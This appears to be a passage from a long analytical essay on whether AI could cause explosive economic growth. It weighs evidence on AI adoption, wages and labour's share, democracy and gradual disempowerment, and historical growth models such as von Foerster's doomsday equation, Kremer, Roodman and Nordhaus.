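The ideas production function shows roughly whether this would be enough. Assume again that λ is 1 and φ is −2, and that ideas normally grow by 1 percent a year. A century of growth in a decade would require ideas to grow by 10 percent a year. That would take ten times the usual research effort at the start and about 200 times by the end, because new ideas would become harder to find. If AI research effort grew 25-fold a year, it would pass 200 times the usual level less than two years after AI systems matched human researchers. Much slower growth would also be enough,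 so the claim doesn't depend on the exact trend.

It depends on research needing little except thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Yudkowsky, expect experiments to hold back some fields much more than others. A century of progress is therefore much more likely in some fields than in all of them.

To show what such a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. Physicists would test an atomic bomb about 200 days after discovering nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. People would not think any faster during an AI-driven acceleration, so they compare it to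 living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that an invention has little effect until people use it widely. This reply works well for electric motors, which raised national productivity only after thousands of factories had changed. It is much weaker for the atomic bomb, which had enormous effects within seven years of the discovery of fission although no ordinary firm or household ever adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, saying it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. So both forecasts could come true, with slow growth in most industries while a few governments and companies gain new powers very quickly. Figures on how many firms use AI can test the first forecast but are little help in testing the second.

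### Users, hours and finished work

Early adoption of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, looks much faster when measured by the number of users than by hours of use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults were using it in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Only 20 percent had adopted personal computers within three years. But most of the people using AI did so rarely, and it assisted with just 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours, an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week.

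The survey put the resulting gain in labour productivity at between 0.125 and 0.875 percent. Both ends of the range imply that an hour of work with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it. If the same gain applied to every working hour, output would rise by 25 percent. Spread over ten years, this would add about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, more than doubling the American rate, but over forty years it would add less than 0.6 points. The same technology could therefore cause a boom or be hard to find in the statistics, depending only on how quickly people adopted it. More capable systems would raise the gain above 25 percent.

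Other figures from those years show the same difference between trying AI and relying on it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor say it had only about 200 million a year later. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan reports that forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, and that nobody seems to have identified a skill that explains this.

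The release of GPT-5 counts partly against Narayanan and Kapoor. OpenAI had offered ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, for almost a year, yet fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. In August 2025 the company released GPT-5, which switched to a thinking model automatically when a question seemed to need it, and use of thinking models rose sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as an example of how slowly methods are turned into products. But the delay had looked like a limit on how fast people adapt, and a better product removed it without users having to learn anything or change their habits.

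All these figures come from 2023 to 2025, when most people used AI as an assistant and did the rest of the job themselves. They are what Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, but they don't contradict the argument about AI workers, because that argument concerns systems that can do whole jobs with little supervision. Fast growth in the number of users doesn't count against the essay either, since anyone would expect many people to try a free chatbot.

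The two sides disagree about how long people take to start using a new ability once a system has it. If institutions set the pace, that delay should stay about the same as AI improves, especially in medicine and law. If the delay comes from people having to learn to use AI and make up for its mistakes, it should shrink with each generation of systems, since better ones need less help. Hours of use and the share of work that nobody checks would be much better evidence of whether the delay is shrinking than the number of users.

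Programming offers an early test, because regulators rarely interfere with it and customers can install new software in minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI to increase the amount of code programmers write much more than the number of programs they release that people want, since someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade customers to change their habits. If AI workers can do those jobs too, the number of finished, widely used programs should grow almost as fast as the amount of code. If new software firms gained a lot and old ones only a little, that would suggest that old routines were the obstacle, and competition could remove it well before the established firms learned to change.

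## Wages, democracy and other trends that may depend on people being needed

If AI systems take over most jobs, firms and governments will need much less from the people who do those jobs now. Over the past two centuries, wages rose many times over and elections spread across much of the world. Perhaps this happened because employers needed workers and rulers needed soldiers and taxpayers, in which case both trends could reverse once machines fill those roles. Or perhaps laws, property and voting rights now sustain themselves, and people could stay rich and free even if nobody needed their work.

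### Two centuries of rising pay

Average pay depends on two numbers:

average pay = labour's share of income × output per worker

In the United States, labour's share of income has stayed at around 60 percent for more than a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). When that share is steady, pay rises as fast as output per worker, which is how American workers became several times richer than their great-grandparents.

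Machines destroyed many trades, but each machine took over only a few tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of American payrolls, attributes continued employment and rising real wages during these changes to the "generality of human capability". That explanation doesn't apply to an AI system with equally general abilities, because the system could also do the jobs workers moved to.

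Wages also lagged far behind output early in Britain's industrialization. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, wages rose faster than output. A forecast based on the first period would have been far too pessimistic about wages, so a few bad decades for workers under AI would not prove that their losses were permanent.

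Labour's share of income matters much more if it can fall a long way. Suppose AI raises output per worker tenfold. If labour's share drops from 60 percent to 6 percent, average pay stays the same. If it drops to 1 percent, average pay falls by five-sixths.

Many economists doubt that human work would become worthless, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or handle 100 customer calls, while a person can write 1 report or handle 5 calls. For each call it handles, the AI system gives up one report, while the person gives up only a fifth of a report. Both sides therefore gain if the person takes calls and the AI system writes reports, even though the AI system is better at both.

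Under this principle, people will always have something to sell, but they may not earn enough to live on. If an AI system costs $1 an hour to run and anyone can start another copy, a call costs one cent and the person earns 5 cents an hour. If computer chips are so scarce that an hour of AI time would earn $1,000 elsewhere, a call costs $10 and the person earns $50 an hour. Scarce chips would protect wages, but their high price would also give firms a strong reason to make more.

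Wages also depend on the speed of automation. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which machines take over tasks in order of complexity. If this happens slowly enough, wages can keep rising, because better machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. If machines eventually do everything, wages collapse. The collapse can come before the last task is automated, if displaced workers move into the remaining jobs faster than investment can equip them. Decades of rising wages therefore don't rule out a later fall.

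Something similar happened to horses. Railways at first created work for them, hauling goods to and from the stations. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, reports that the number of working horses in England peaked at about 3.25 million in 1901, long after railways had spread, and fell below 2 million by 1924. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. Comparative advantage still applied after motor vehicles arrived and, as Clark observes, there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage became too low to pay for the horse's feed.

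The comparison with horses is fair for the price of labour but poor for what happens to the workers. The number of horses fell largely because owners stopped breeding them. Unlike horses, people own houses, shares and pension funds, so they would receive some of the income that moved from labour to capital, and they can vote to tax the rest. Many households own very little, however, and would differ from horses mostly in having political power.

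### Why rulers shared power

In 2021 the researcher Ben Garfinkel asked whether democracy might be a fad. Dictatorship was the usual form of government for almost five thousand years after the first states appeared, and democracy became common only in the last two hundred. He pointed out that trends of that length often reverse. Democracy in ancient Greece lasted a few centuries, and witch-hunting in Europe rose and vanished in about two. He estimated about a four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now, assuming that people and states still exist.

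This is an outside view based on a questionable set of past cases. Garfinkel himself noted that Christianity and Islam have kept their gains for well over a thousand years. One reader objected that he had not counted how often two-century trends reverse, so "often" could mean one in twenty.

The five thousand years of dictatorship had exceptions. In Democracy Paradox's podcast interview *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (2021), the political scientist David Stasavage says that early forms of democracy emerged independently in many societies, including the Huron of North America. Leaders in such societies needed others' agreement before they could act. In his book on the subject, Stasavage argues that early democracy died out as societies grew, rulers found new ways to monitor what people produced, and moving away became harder. So sharing power is much older than Garfinkel's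 trend, but the reasons for its decline support Garfinkel's worry, since rulers stopped asking for consent when they could collect revenue without it.

Garfinkel relied partly on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's 2000 theory of why a ruling class would give away votes instead of just money. Suppose a revolution would bring the poor a net gain of 5 a year, but they can organise one only in a crisis, about one year in ten. The rich can offer them 8 during the crisis, but the poor expect the payments to stop when the danger passes. The offer is therefore worth only 0.8 a year on average, so they revolt. If the rich extend the vote instead, the poor can set taxes in quiet years as well. Even if this brings them only 6 a year, it is better for them than a revolution.

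Acemoglu and Robinson applied this to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. They quote Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's 1832 reform, who wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution" (cited in *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel's 2026 review of research on democracy and automation).

The theory also implies that a permanent threat of revolution would make votes unnecessary, because the rich would have to keep paying every year even without them. In the model, votes matter because people keep them after the threat has passed.

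Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause and reviews several other possible causes. Each gives ordinary people some kind of leverage that AI could remove.

| Why elites extended rights | Source of people's leverage | How AI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of revolt | Crowds and strikes were expensive to suppress | Automated surveillance and policing |
| Mass armies | Rulers needed willing recruits | Autonomous weapons |
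| Costly wars | Governments needed people to pay more tax | Revenue from AI companies |
| Skilled industry | Owners profited from an educated workforce | Machines that do skilled work |

Von Knebel argues against the first explanation, the threat of revolt, by noting that heavily armed populations are not noticeably more likely to live in democracies. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the power to revolt, since a general strike needs no guns. The military explanation has better support, because most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. The explanation based on skilled industry is weaker because, as von Knebel notes, schooling took decades to bring benefits and any single factory owner gained little from it.

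None of these explanations implies that being needed is enough to bring democracy. Kings needed peasants and slave owners needed slaves, without giving them much political power. Industrialization seems to have changed this by enabling people to collectively refuse to cooperate, which could badly hurt those in charge. A forecast about democracy should therefore account for how much harm ordinary people could still do by refusing to work, fight or pay.

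Garfinkel thought that automation would leave them with very little of this power and give elites more to fear from voters. In an industrial economy, breaking up a factory destroys much of its value, and moderate spending on schools helps the factory's owner. If nobody worked, most income would come from investments or welfare payments. Voters might then demand drastic redistribution, which would do little damage to production. He compared the present to a valley, with conditions that are bad for democracy before industrialisation and after automation. He also warned that theories of democratisation are very hard to confirm, and he based his prediction on the long historical record as well as on theory.

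### Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse

Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning from government to society as a whole. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and these systems can't run without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to miss because it has held in every society so far.

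The argument starts with competition. Firms that hand decisions to better and cheaper AI systems outcompete firms that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. As people lose wages, they have less to spend, so businesses have less reason to make what people want. Consumer spending is now about 70 percent of American output. A government that collects its revenue from AI companies has less reason to educate citizens or keep them content. If AI systems also replace police and soldiers, there will be no people in those jobs who could refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Culture could also come to depend less on people, as AI systems write most of the news and songs and become many people's closest companions.

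Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI to pay everyone an income would leave people dependent on a government that no longer needed them. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but control very little, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Neither outcome requires an AI system to disobey anyone or seek power.

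*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. This is a weakness because people who are losing their jobs can still vote and strike during most of the transition, and could slow it down by doing so. The scenario can happen only if the change is gradual enough that few people resist, or fast enough that resistance comes too late.

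*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, focuses more on the people who own the AI. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then to replace workers at progressively higher levels. Once owners and governments earn their income from AI, they would neglect schools and health because spending on them would bring no return. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens badly.

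In an earlier essay of the same name, Drago argued that artificial general intelligence, AI that could do almost any human job, would resemble coal or oil more than the plough or the steam engine, because only immensely wealthy organisations could develop it and a few would control it. The comparison works for the cost of building such systems but less well for using them, because anyone with enough computers can run a copy of a published AI model, which isn't possible with oil. Drago and Laine's remedies rely on this difference. They want developers to spread AI that makes individuals more capable, and their summary of the series also calls for bringing institutions closer to ordinary people.

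### Governments that live on oil

Rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from a resource such as oil, are cited in both arguments. In a 2001 study of 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. He suggested that oil money lets a government keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces, and that it makes a country richer without drawing many people into skilled work.

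Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011. Oil states may have differed from other countries before anyone found oil, so comparing the two groups can mislead. Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time instead, using records going back to 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long record hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. After governments took over the industry, oil wealth did make a transition to democracy less likely.

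If Andersen and Ross are right, profits that went to private AI companies would affect politics differently from profits that went straight to a ruler, although the companies might gain a great deal of political influence themselves. Von Knebel gives another reason oil might hinder democracy. Its owners can't move it abroad to escape taxes, so they have more to fear from voters. This may apply less to software, which is easy to move, than to data centres and power stations.

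Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Its history suggests that it is harder to take away existing rights than to win new ones. The Gulf monarchies raise a different problem for the idea that being needed gives people power. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of residents and do most of the work, yet they have no vote and few other political rights. Most citizens, whose labour the economy hardly needs, live comfortably but have little say over their rulers. Their position is quite close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. But even these governments need human soldiers and officials, so no oil state shows what would happen if rulers needed nobody.

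### What could keep people's rights in place

One reason for optimism is that, in practice, rights don't depend on each person's economic usefulness. Pensioners in rich democracies do no paid work, yet they keep their property, vote in large numbers and receive more public money than most other groups. Hardly anyone proposes taking away their vote because they have stopped working. Their position might be less secure if nobody worked, though, since they now have working relatives and most workers expect to retire one day.

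Well-established democracies have also proved durable. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, found that the share of countries with democratic governments was at or near its highest ever, and that the historical record implied an extremely low risk of breakdown in the United States. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) found that, between 1920 and 2019, democracies that began to slide towards authoritarian rule survived more often than they broke down. Von Knebel cites a bleaker study, in which only about a fifth of democracies survived once a slide had begun. The findings probably differ so much because researchers disagree about when a slide begins.

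*Why Democracies Survive* credits economic development with much of democracy's survival. But in nearly every rich democracy so far, development has meant that most adults earned wages and paid taxes. We therefore can't tell from the historical record whether wealth protects democracy by itself or only when it comes from people's work. The same problem arises in estimating the effect of the kind of mind doing the thinking, which has never varied.

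Acemoglu and Robinson's theory gives some support to the optimists, because the vote was meant to outlast the threat that won it. Elites can take the vote back, though, if suppressing resistance becomes easy enough. Competition between countries might discourage them from doing so. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that democracy spread through competitive pressure, not moral enlightenment. Von Knebel reports an estimate that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 percent. Democracies might keep this advantage after automation if it comes from free debate and the removal of bad leaders, but they would lose it if it comes from better-educated workers.

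People may also keep their property after their work is no longer needed. In the same interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud recalled that English aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Their example is also encouraging, because the law went on protecting what they had, and many of their descendants lived very well on a shrinking share of the economy. If AI made output a hundred times as large, 1 percent of it would equal everything the world produces today. A small share could therefore keep everyone comfortable, provided that the price of land and energy didn't rise as fast as output, but it would not give them much control over the rest of the economy.

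### Young workers since ChatGPT

The employment figures so far come from a period when AI can do parts of many jobs but very few whole ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how far AI could do or speed up their tasks. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

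Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent. Firms mostly cut back on hiring young people rather than dismissing those they already employed, and base pay changed little. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. This pattern resembles the first stage Drago and Laine predicted. However, the gap shrinks when the researchers control for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

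Remote work is one alternative to AI as an explanation for the rise in young graduates' unemployment, since beginners who are rarely in the office are harder to train. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimates that remote work explains 64 percent of the rise since the pandemic, according to The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment* (2026). The rate rose from 3.1 to 3.7 percent, so remote work would account for about 0.4 percentage points.

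*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026. Fairlie and Wu thought this might be the first summer when workplaces used AI widely enough to affect them. The unemployment rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3 percent (the Greek news site Reporter.gr, 2026), within the range of 6.3 to 7.8 percent for earlier summers since 2022 (TechRadar, *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*). Graduates also did not do significantly worse relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two points to the rate, but this wider measure showed no significant increase either.

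Both studies can be right, because a graduate who can't get a programming job and becomes a sales assistant reduces employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. The 19 percent gap also reflects growth in less exposed jobs, but about half of the gap would remain if those jobs had not grown.

By contrast, NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports on a study of more than 21,000 American firms in which the heaviest investors in AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 percent in the two years after adopting it. Successful firms may both buy more AI and hire more people, so the study doesn't establish that AI creates junior jobs.

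Early studies may also miss new jobs because of how they choose firms. The main ADP sample follows only companies that existed throughout the period, so it leaves out any that started later. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that the jobs a new technology eliminates show up before the jobs it creates. It separates existing employers from later entrants in American data from 1978 to 1998. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results in the ADP data when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but they caution that ADP's clients may not fully represent new businesses.

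Even if we could measure these effects perfectly, we would learn little about a world that needs hardly any human work. Earlier technologies also hurt particular groups while raising wages in the long run, so a 19 percent gap among the young fits the historical pattern. And in Korinek and Suh's model, workers can prosper until shortly before wages collapse, so a calm summer doesn't rule out the pessimistic view. A sustained fall in labour's share of income while output grew quickly would be much stronger evidence for that view. Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and other capital. For democracy, the most informative cases would be countries where AI profits had replaced wage taxes as the main source of government revenue and voters could still remove the government.

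## Whether the long record of growth shows a pattern at all

Pay has been rising and elections spreading for about two centuries, but estimates of population and output go back thousands of years. Some researchers see in these estimates a single curve that has been getting steeper since farming began. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the most famous version of this idea in the journal *Science* in November 1960. They calculated that population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. That date has just passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive.

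### The doomsday equation

Fruit flies in a bottle multiply until they crowd one another, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought people might do the opposite. People can talk and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming hunger and other dangers, and may therefore grow faster. They assumed that the percentage growth rate rises with population, and fitted the resulting hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

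N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The population roughly doubles each time the years left until 2026.87 halve. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the doubling times this implies: about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

The exact day was a joke, as 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains this in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), and adds that the paper gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way. But the equation was a serious attempt to describe the data, with a typical error of about 7 percent. The actual figures below are United Nations estimates. The reference site FindEasy lists most of the earlier ones, and Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the last.

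| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| Mid-2026 | about 475 | 8.3 |

For three decades the real population was ahead of the predicted curve. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists among the follow-ups his own 1987 piece in *Science*, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), population began to fall behind the curve around 1993.

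The growth rate had fallen behind much earlier. Between 1960 and 1974 population grew by 2.1 percent a year, while the equation predicted 1.7. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by 1.7 percent a year, while the equation predicted 2.2. So the pattern had already broken when Umpleby's piece appeared, but faster growth in earlier years had put the total ahead of schedule, which hid the break. A forecaster who checks only whether the total is on schedule can miss a change in the growth rate for more than a decade.

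Von Foerster and his co-authors were confident partly because they were extending two thousand years of data by only about 4 percent. That figure is right in calendar time, but the extrapolation was far larger when measured by growth. Population had doubled not quite five times in those two thousand years, and the curve needed more than three further doublings between 1958 and 2020.

The date also depended on how the equation was fitted to the data. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the equation, suggests that a curve reaching infinity around 2100 matches the data reasonably well. That curve fits recent years poorly, since it has population growing at 0.8 percent in 1960, less than half the real rate. Still, a reader judging by eye could move doomsday by seventy years, far more than the paper's margin of error.

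Even with plenty of food and no contraception, the equation would have failed by early this century, because people take years to grow up and usually have one child at a time. It predicted that the population would be growing 4 percent a year by about 2002, roughly the fastest that births have ever made a whole country grow, and that the rate would keep rising after that.

### More people, more ideas

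The economist Michael Kremer gave the curve a fuller explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), using population estimates that went back a million years. He assumed that each person has some small chance of a useful idea, and that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas:

growth rate of technology = c × population

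For most of history, he argued, the extra output from better technology went into feeding more people, so population grew in step with technology:

growth rate of population = m × growth rate of technology = m × c × population

Here c is the effect of each person on technology and m is the effect of technology on the number of people the land can feed. If a population of 100 million grows by 0.05 percent a year, one of 200 million grows by 0.1 percent and one of 400 million by 0.2 percent. This is again hyperbolic growth, here because more people improve technology and better technology lets the land feed more people.

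Kremer also had evidence independent of the curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off several populations from one another. By about 1500, the Old World, with the most land and people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out. His theory predicts this order. But there are only five cases, and larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain much of the ranking.

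The feedback broke when higher output stopped leading to faster population growth, because richer families had fewer children. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since more than halved. The United Nations (2024) expects the total to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Von Foerster and his colleagues had forecast what would happen if the earlier pattern continued, and had recommended changing it by limiting the average family to just over two children.

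Davidson infers that AI workers could restore the feedback. They would not have to grow up or depend on parents wanting large families, so the biological limit on the old curve would not apply. AI Impacts cautiously notes that doubling times much shorter than ten to twenty years would need radical changes in fertility, unless machine intelligence can substitute for human labour.

Others take the episode as a warning. Cohen, quoted by the Slovenian news site 24ur in *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, says that von Foerster's picture was correct just as it was ceasing to be, and that nobody knew this at the time. That is a little generous, because by 1960 families in many rich countries had been getting smaller for generations, despite the post-war baby boom. Evidence about the step that failed was therefore available in the records of particular countries, though a curve fitted to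 the world total couldn't show it.

I think both readings are compatible, because the same feedback could start again with AI and then fail at a different step.

A forecast that relies on AI to do research has to account for each step, including the supply of chips, energy and experiments, as well as the shape of the past growth curve.

### Roodman's random histories

A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and luck. David Roodman added them in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. He used estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion, which is simply 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. In simplified notation, his model is

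dY/Y = (sY^B + δ)dt + σY^(B/2)dW

Y is gross world product, and dY/Y is its percentage growth over a short time dt. dW is a random shock, good or bad, and σ sets the size of the shocks. The numbers s, B, δ and σ come from the data. If B is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If B is above zero, a larger economy tends to grow faster. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, which means each doubling of output raises the main part of the growth rate by about 46 percent.

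Shocks have lasting effects in this model. A plague shrinks the economy, which then grows more slowly and takes off later. Roodman ran the model many times from 10,000 BC to produce alternative histories. In one, the economy exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it still hadn't by AD 5000. The real series mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these histories, which is a very good fit.

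In a harder test, he fitted the model only to data before a given date, simulated growth up to that date, and checked where the real figure fell among the results. If the model were right, the 14 real figures he tested, from 1600 to 2019, should have been spread evenly from the lowest percentile to the highest.

| Period | Real output compared with the model's forecasts |
|---|---|
| 1820 | 95th percentile |
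| 1870 and 1913 | Also unexpectedly high, above the 90th percentile |
| 1990 to 2019 | Four unexpectedly low figures in a row |

Among 14 independent draws, three in a row would land above the 90th percentile only about 1 percent of the time. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth had broken with the past and that recent growth was slower and steadier than the earlier record implied. His model therefore describes the broad acceleration well, but not the two periods that matter most for a forecast, the last great change in growth and the present.

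Starting from 2019, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Under the model, the chance that no explosion ever happens is one in 10^69. That figure is meaningful only if the model is correct, and the chance that the model is wrong is far larger. The median date also depends on growth having already recovered. On a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047, the economy would have been growing more than 6 percent a year in 2019. It had actually doubled since 2000, which is about 3.7 percent a year.

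Roodman took his model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops being accurate at some point, as Newtonian physics does near the speed of light. When he added natural resources to a related model, output rose sharply, used up the resources and then collapsed. So accelerating growth in the past is compatible with a future crash as well as a boom. If the long pattern did continue, he thought AI was the most plausible way.

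Roodman also pointed out that steady growth is not a neutral assumption. In the standard model associated with the economist Robert Solow, technology improves at a fixed rate that the model does not explain, and this keeps growth steady. When Roodman let richer economies invest more in technology, as real ones do, his models became unstable. That weakens any claim that 2 or 3 percent growth is the natural state of an economy, but he found the instability in equations, while actual growth in rich countries has been fairly steady for the last century.

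### Garfinkel's doubts about the data

All these curves depend on figures for times when almost nobody counted people. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates many researchers use, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Ben Garfinkel wrote in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

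Garfinkel tested the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He agreed that growth accelerated in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he found almost nothing to suggest that this continued an older trend, and thought a single transition from slow to fast growth fitted the evidence at least as well. When he fitted population figures up to 1700, the exponent that corresponds to B was between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which means ordinary exponential growth, but also values that lead to infinity, so the early data don't rule out acceleration either.

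The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied at length. He accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were very unreliable, and showed how much depends on them. Suppose population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have multiplied by

5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000

The evidence that population growth sped up before 1500 can disappear if the estimate for one date is wrong by a factor of two or so. If population had grown before AD 1 at the rate estimated for AD 1 to 1500, 4 million people would have become about 50 billion by AD 1. That is absurd, so on these estimates growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, to about 400 million people, which is not far above the usual estimates.

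Christiano did not think this favoured Hanson's idea of separate growth modes. Three joined exponential curves have more adjustable numbers than one accelerating curve, so they should fit better, but they fit the relatively good data since 1500 badly. He also objected to using the familiar story of two great revolutions as evidence, because it comes from much the same guesswork as the population figures.

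Garfinkel answered that the centuries after 1500 can't show which of the two views is right. A transition lasting several hundred years would also look like acceleration, and potatoes and maize from the Americas gave population an unusual boost. He also thought that foraging, farming and industrial economies grew for very different reasons. Nomadic foragers, for example, could hardly accumulate capital, and organised research played almost no part in growth before industry. Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden change less likely, unless something made them all arise together. Garfinkel thought they had arisen at roughly the same time, and that some had caused others.

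Roodman largely sided with Christiano. He noted that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, whereas any value above zero eventually produces an explosion. Without shocks or the δ term, an economy that starts out growing at 1 percent a year reaches infinity after 100 years if B is 1 and after 200 years if B is 0.5. Roodman also argued that nobody can say which curve fits better without stating how large and how persistent the errors may be, because any curve fits if the errors can take any form. But he accepted that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that no more of these episodes will come.

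The practical disagreement is smaller than the length of the exchange suggests. Christiano's conclusion from history was only that another acceleration may or may not come soon, and he said that conceding every disputed point would not change it. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky similarly argues that losing the smooth curve would weaken the case for an AI-driven explosion without removing it, because separate growth modes also allow another jump and the theoretical argument about AI doesn't rely on ancient data. I find that persuasive

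 as far as theory goes, but it also means that the ancient record can add little support to the theory. Better archaeological estimates for AD 1 and earlier could show whether growth was accelerating before 1500. They could not show whether AI systems will take the place of the missing children in Kremer's loop.

### Nordhaus's search for early signs

The economist William Nordhaus looked for evidence in recent statistics instead. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, he reasoned that computing could cause explosive growth only if it readily replaced other goods and inputs. If it did replace them, its share of the economy would grow as it got cheaper.

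If the information sector grows by 10 percent a year and everything else by 1 percent, total growth depends on the information sector's share of the economy. At a share of 5 percent, total growth is about 1.5 percent. At 50 percent it is 5.5 percent, and at 90 percent it is 9.1 percent. Fast progress in computing adds little to total growth until the sector's share is large, so the share should rise visibly before total growth speeds up.

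| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result for the United States |
|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No, it had slowed |
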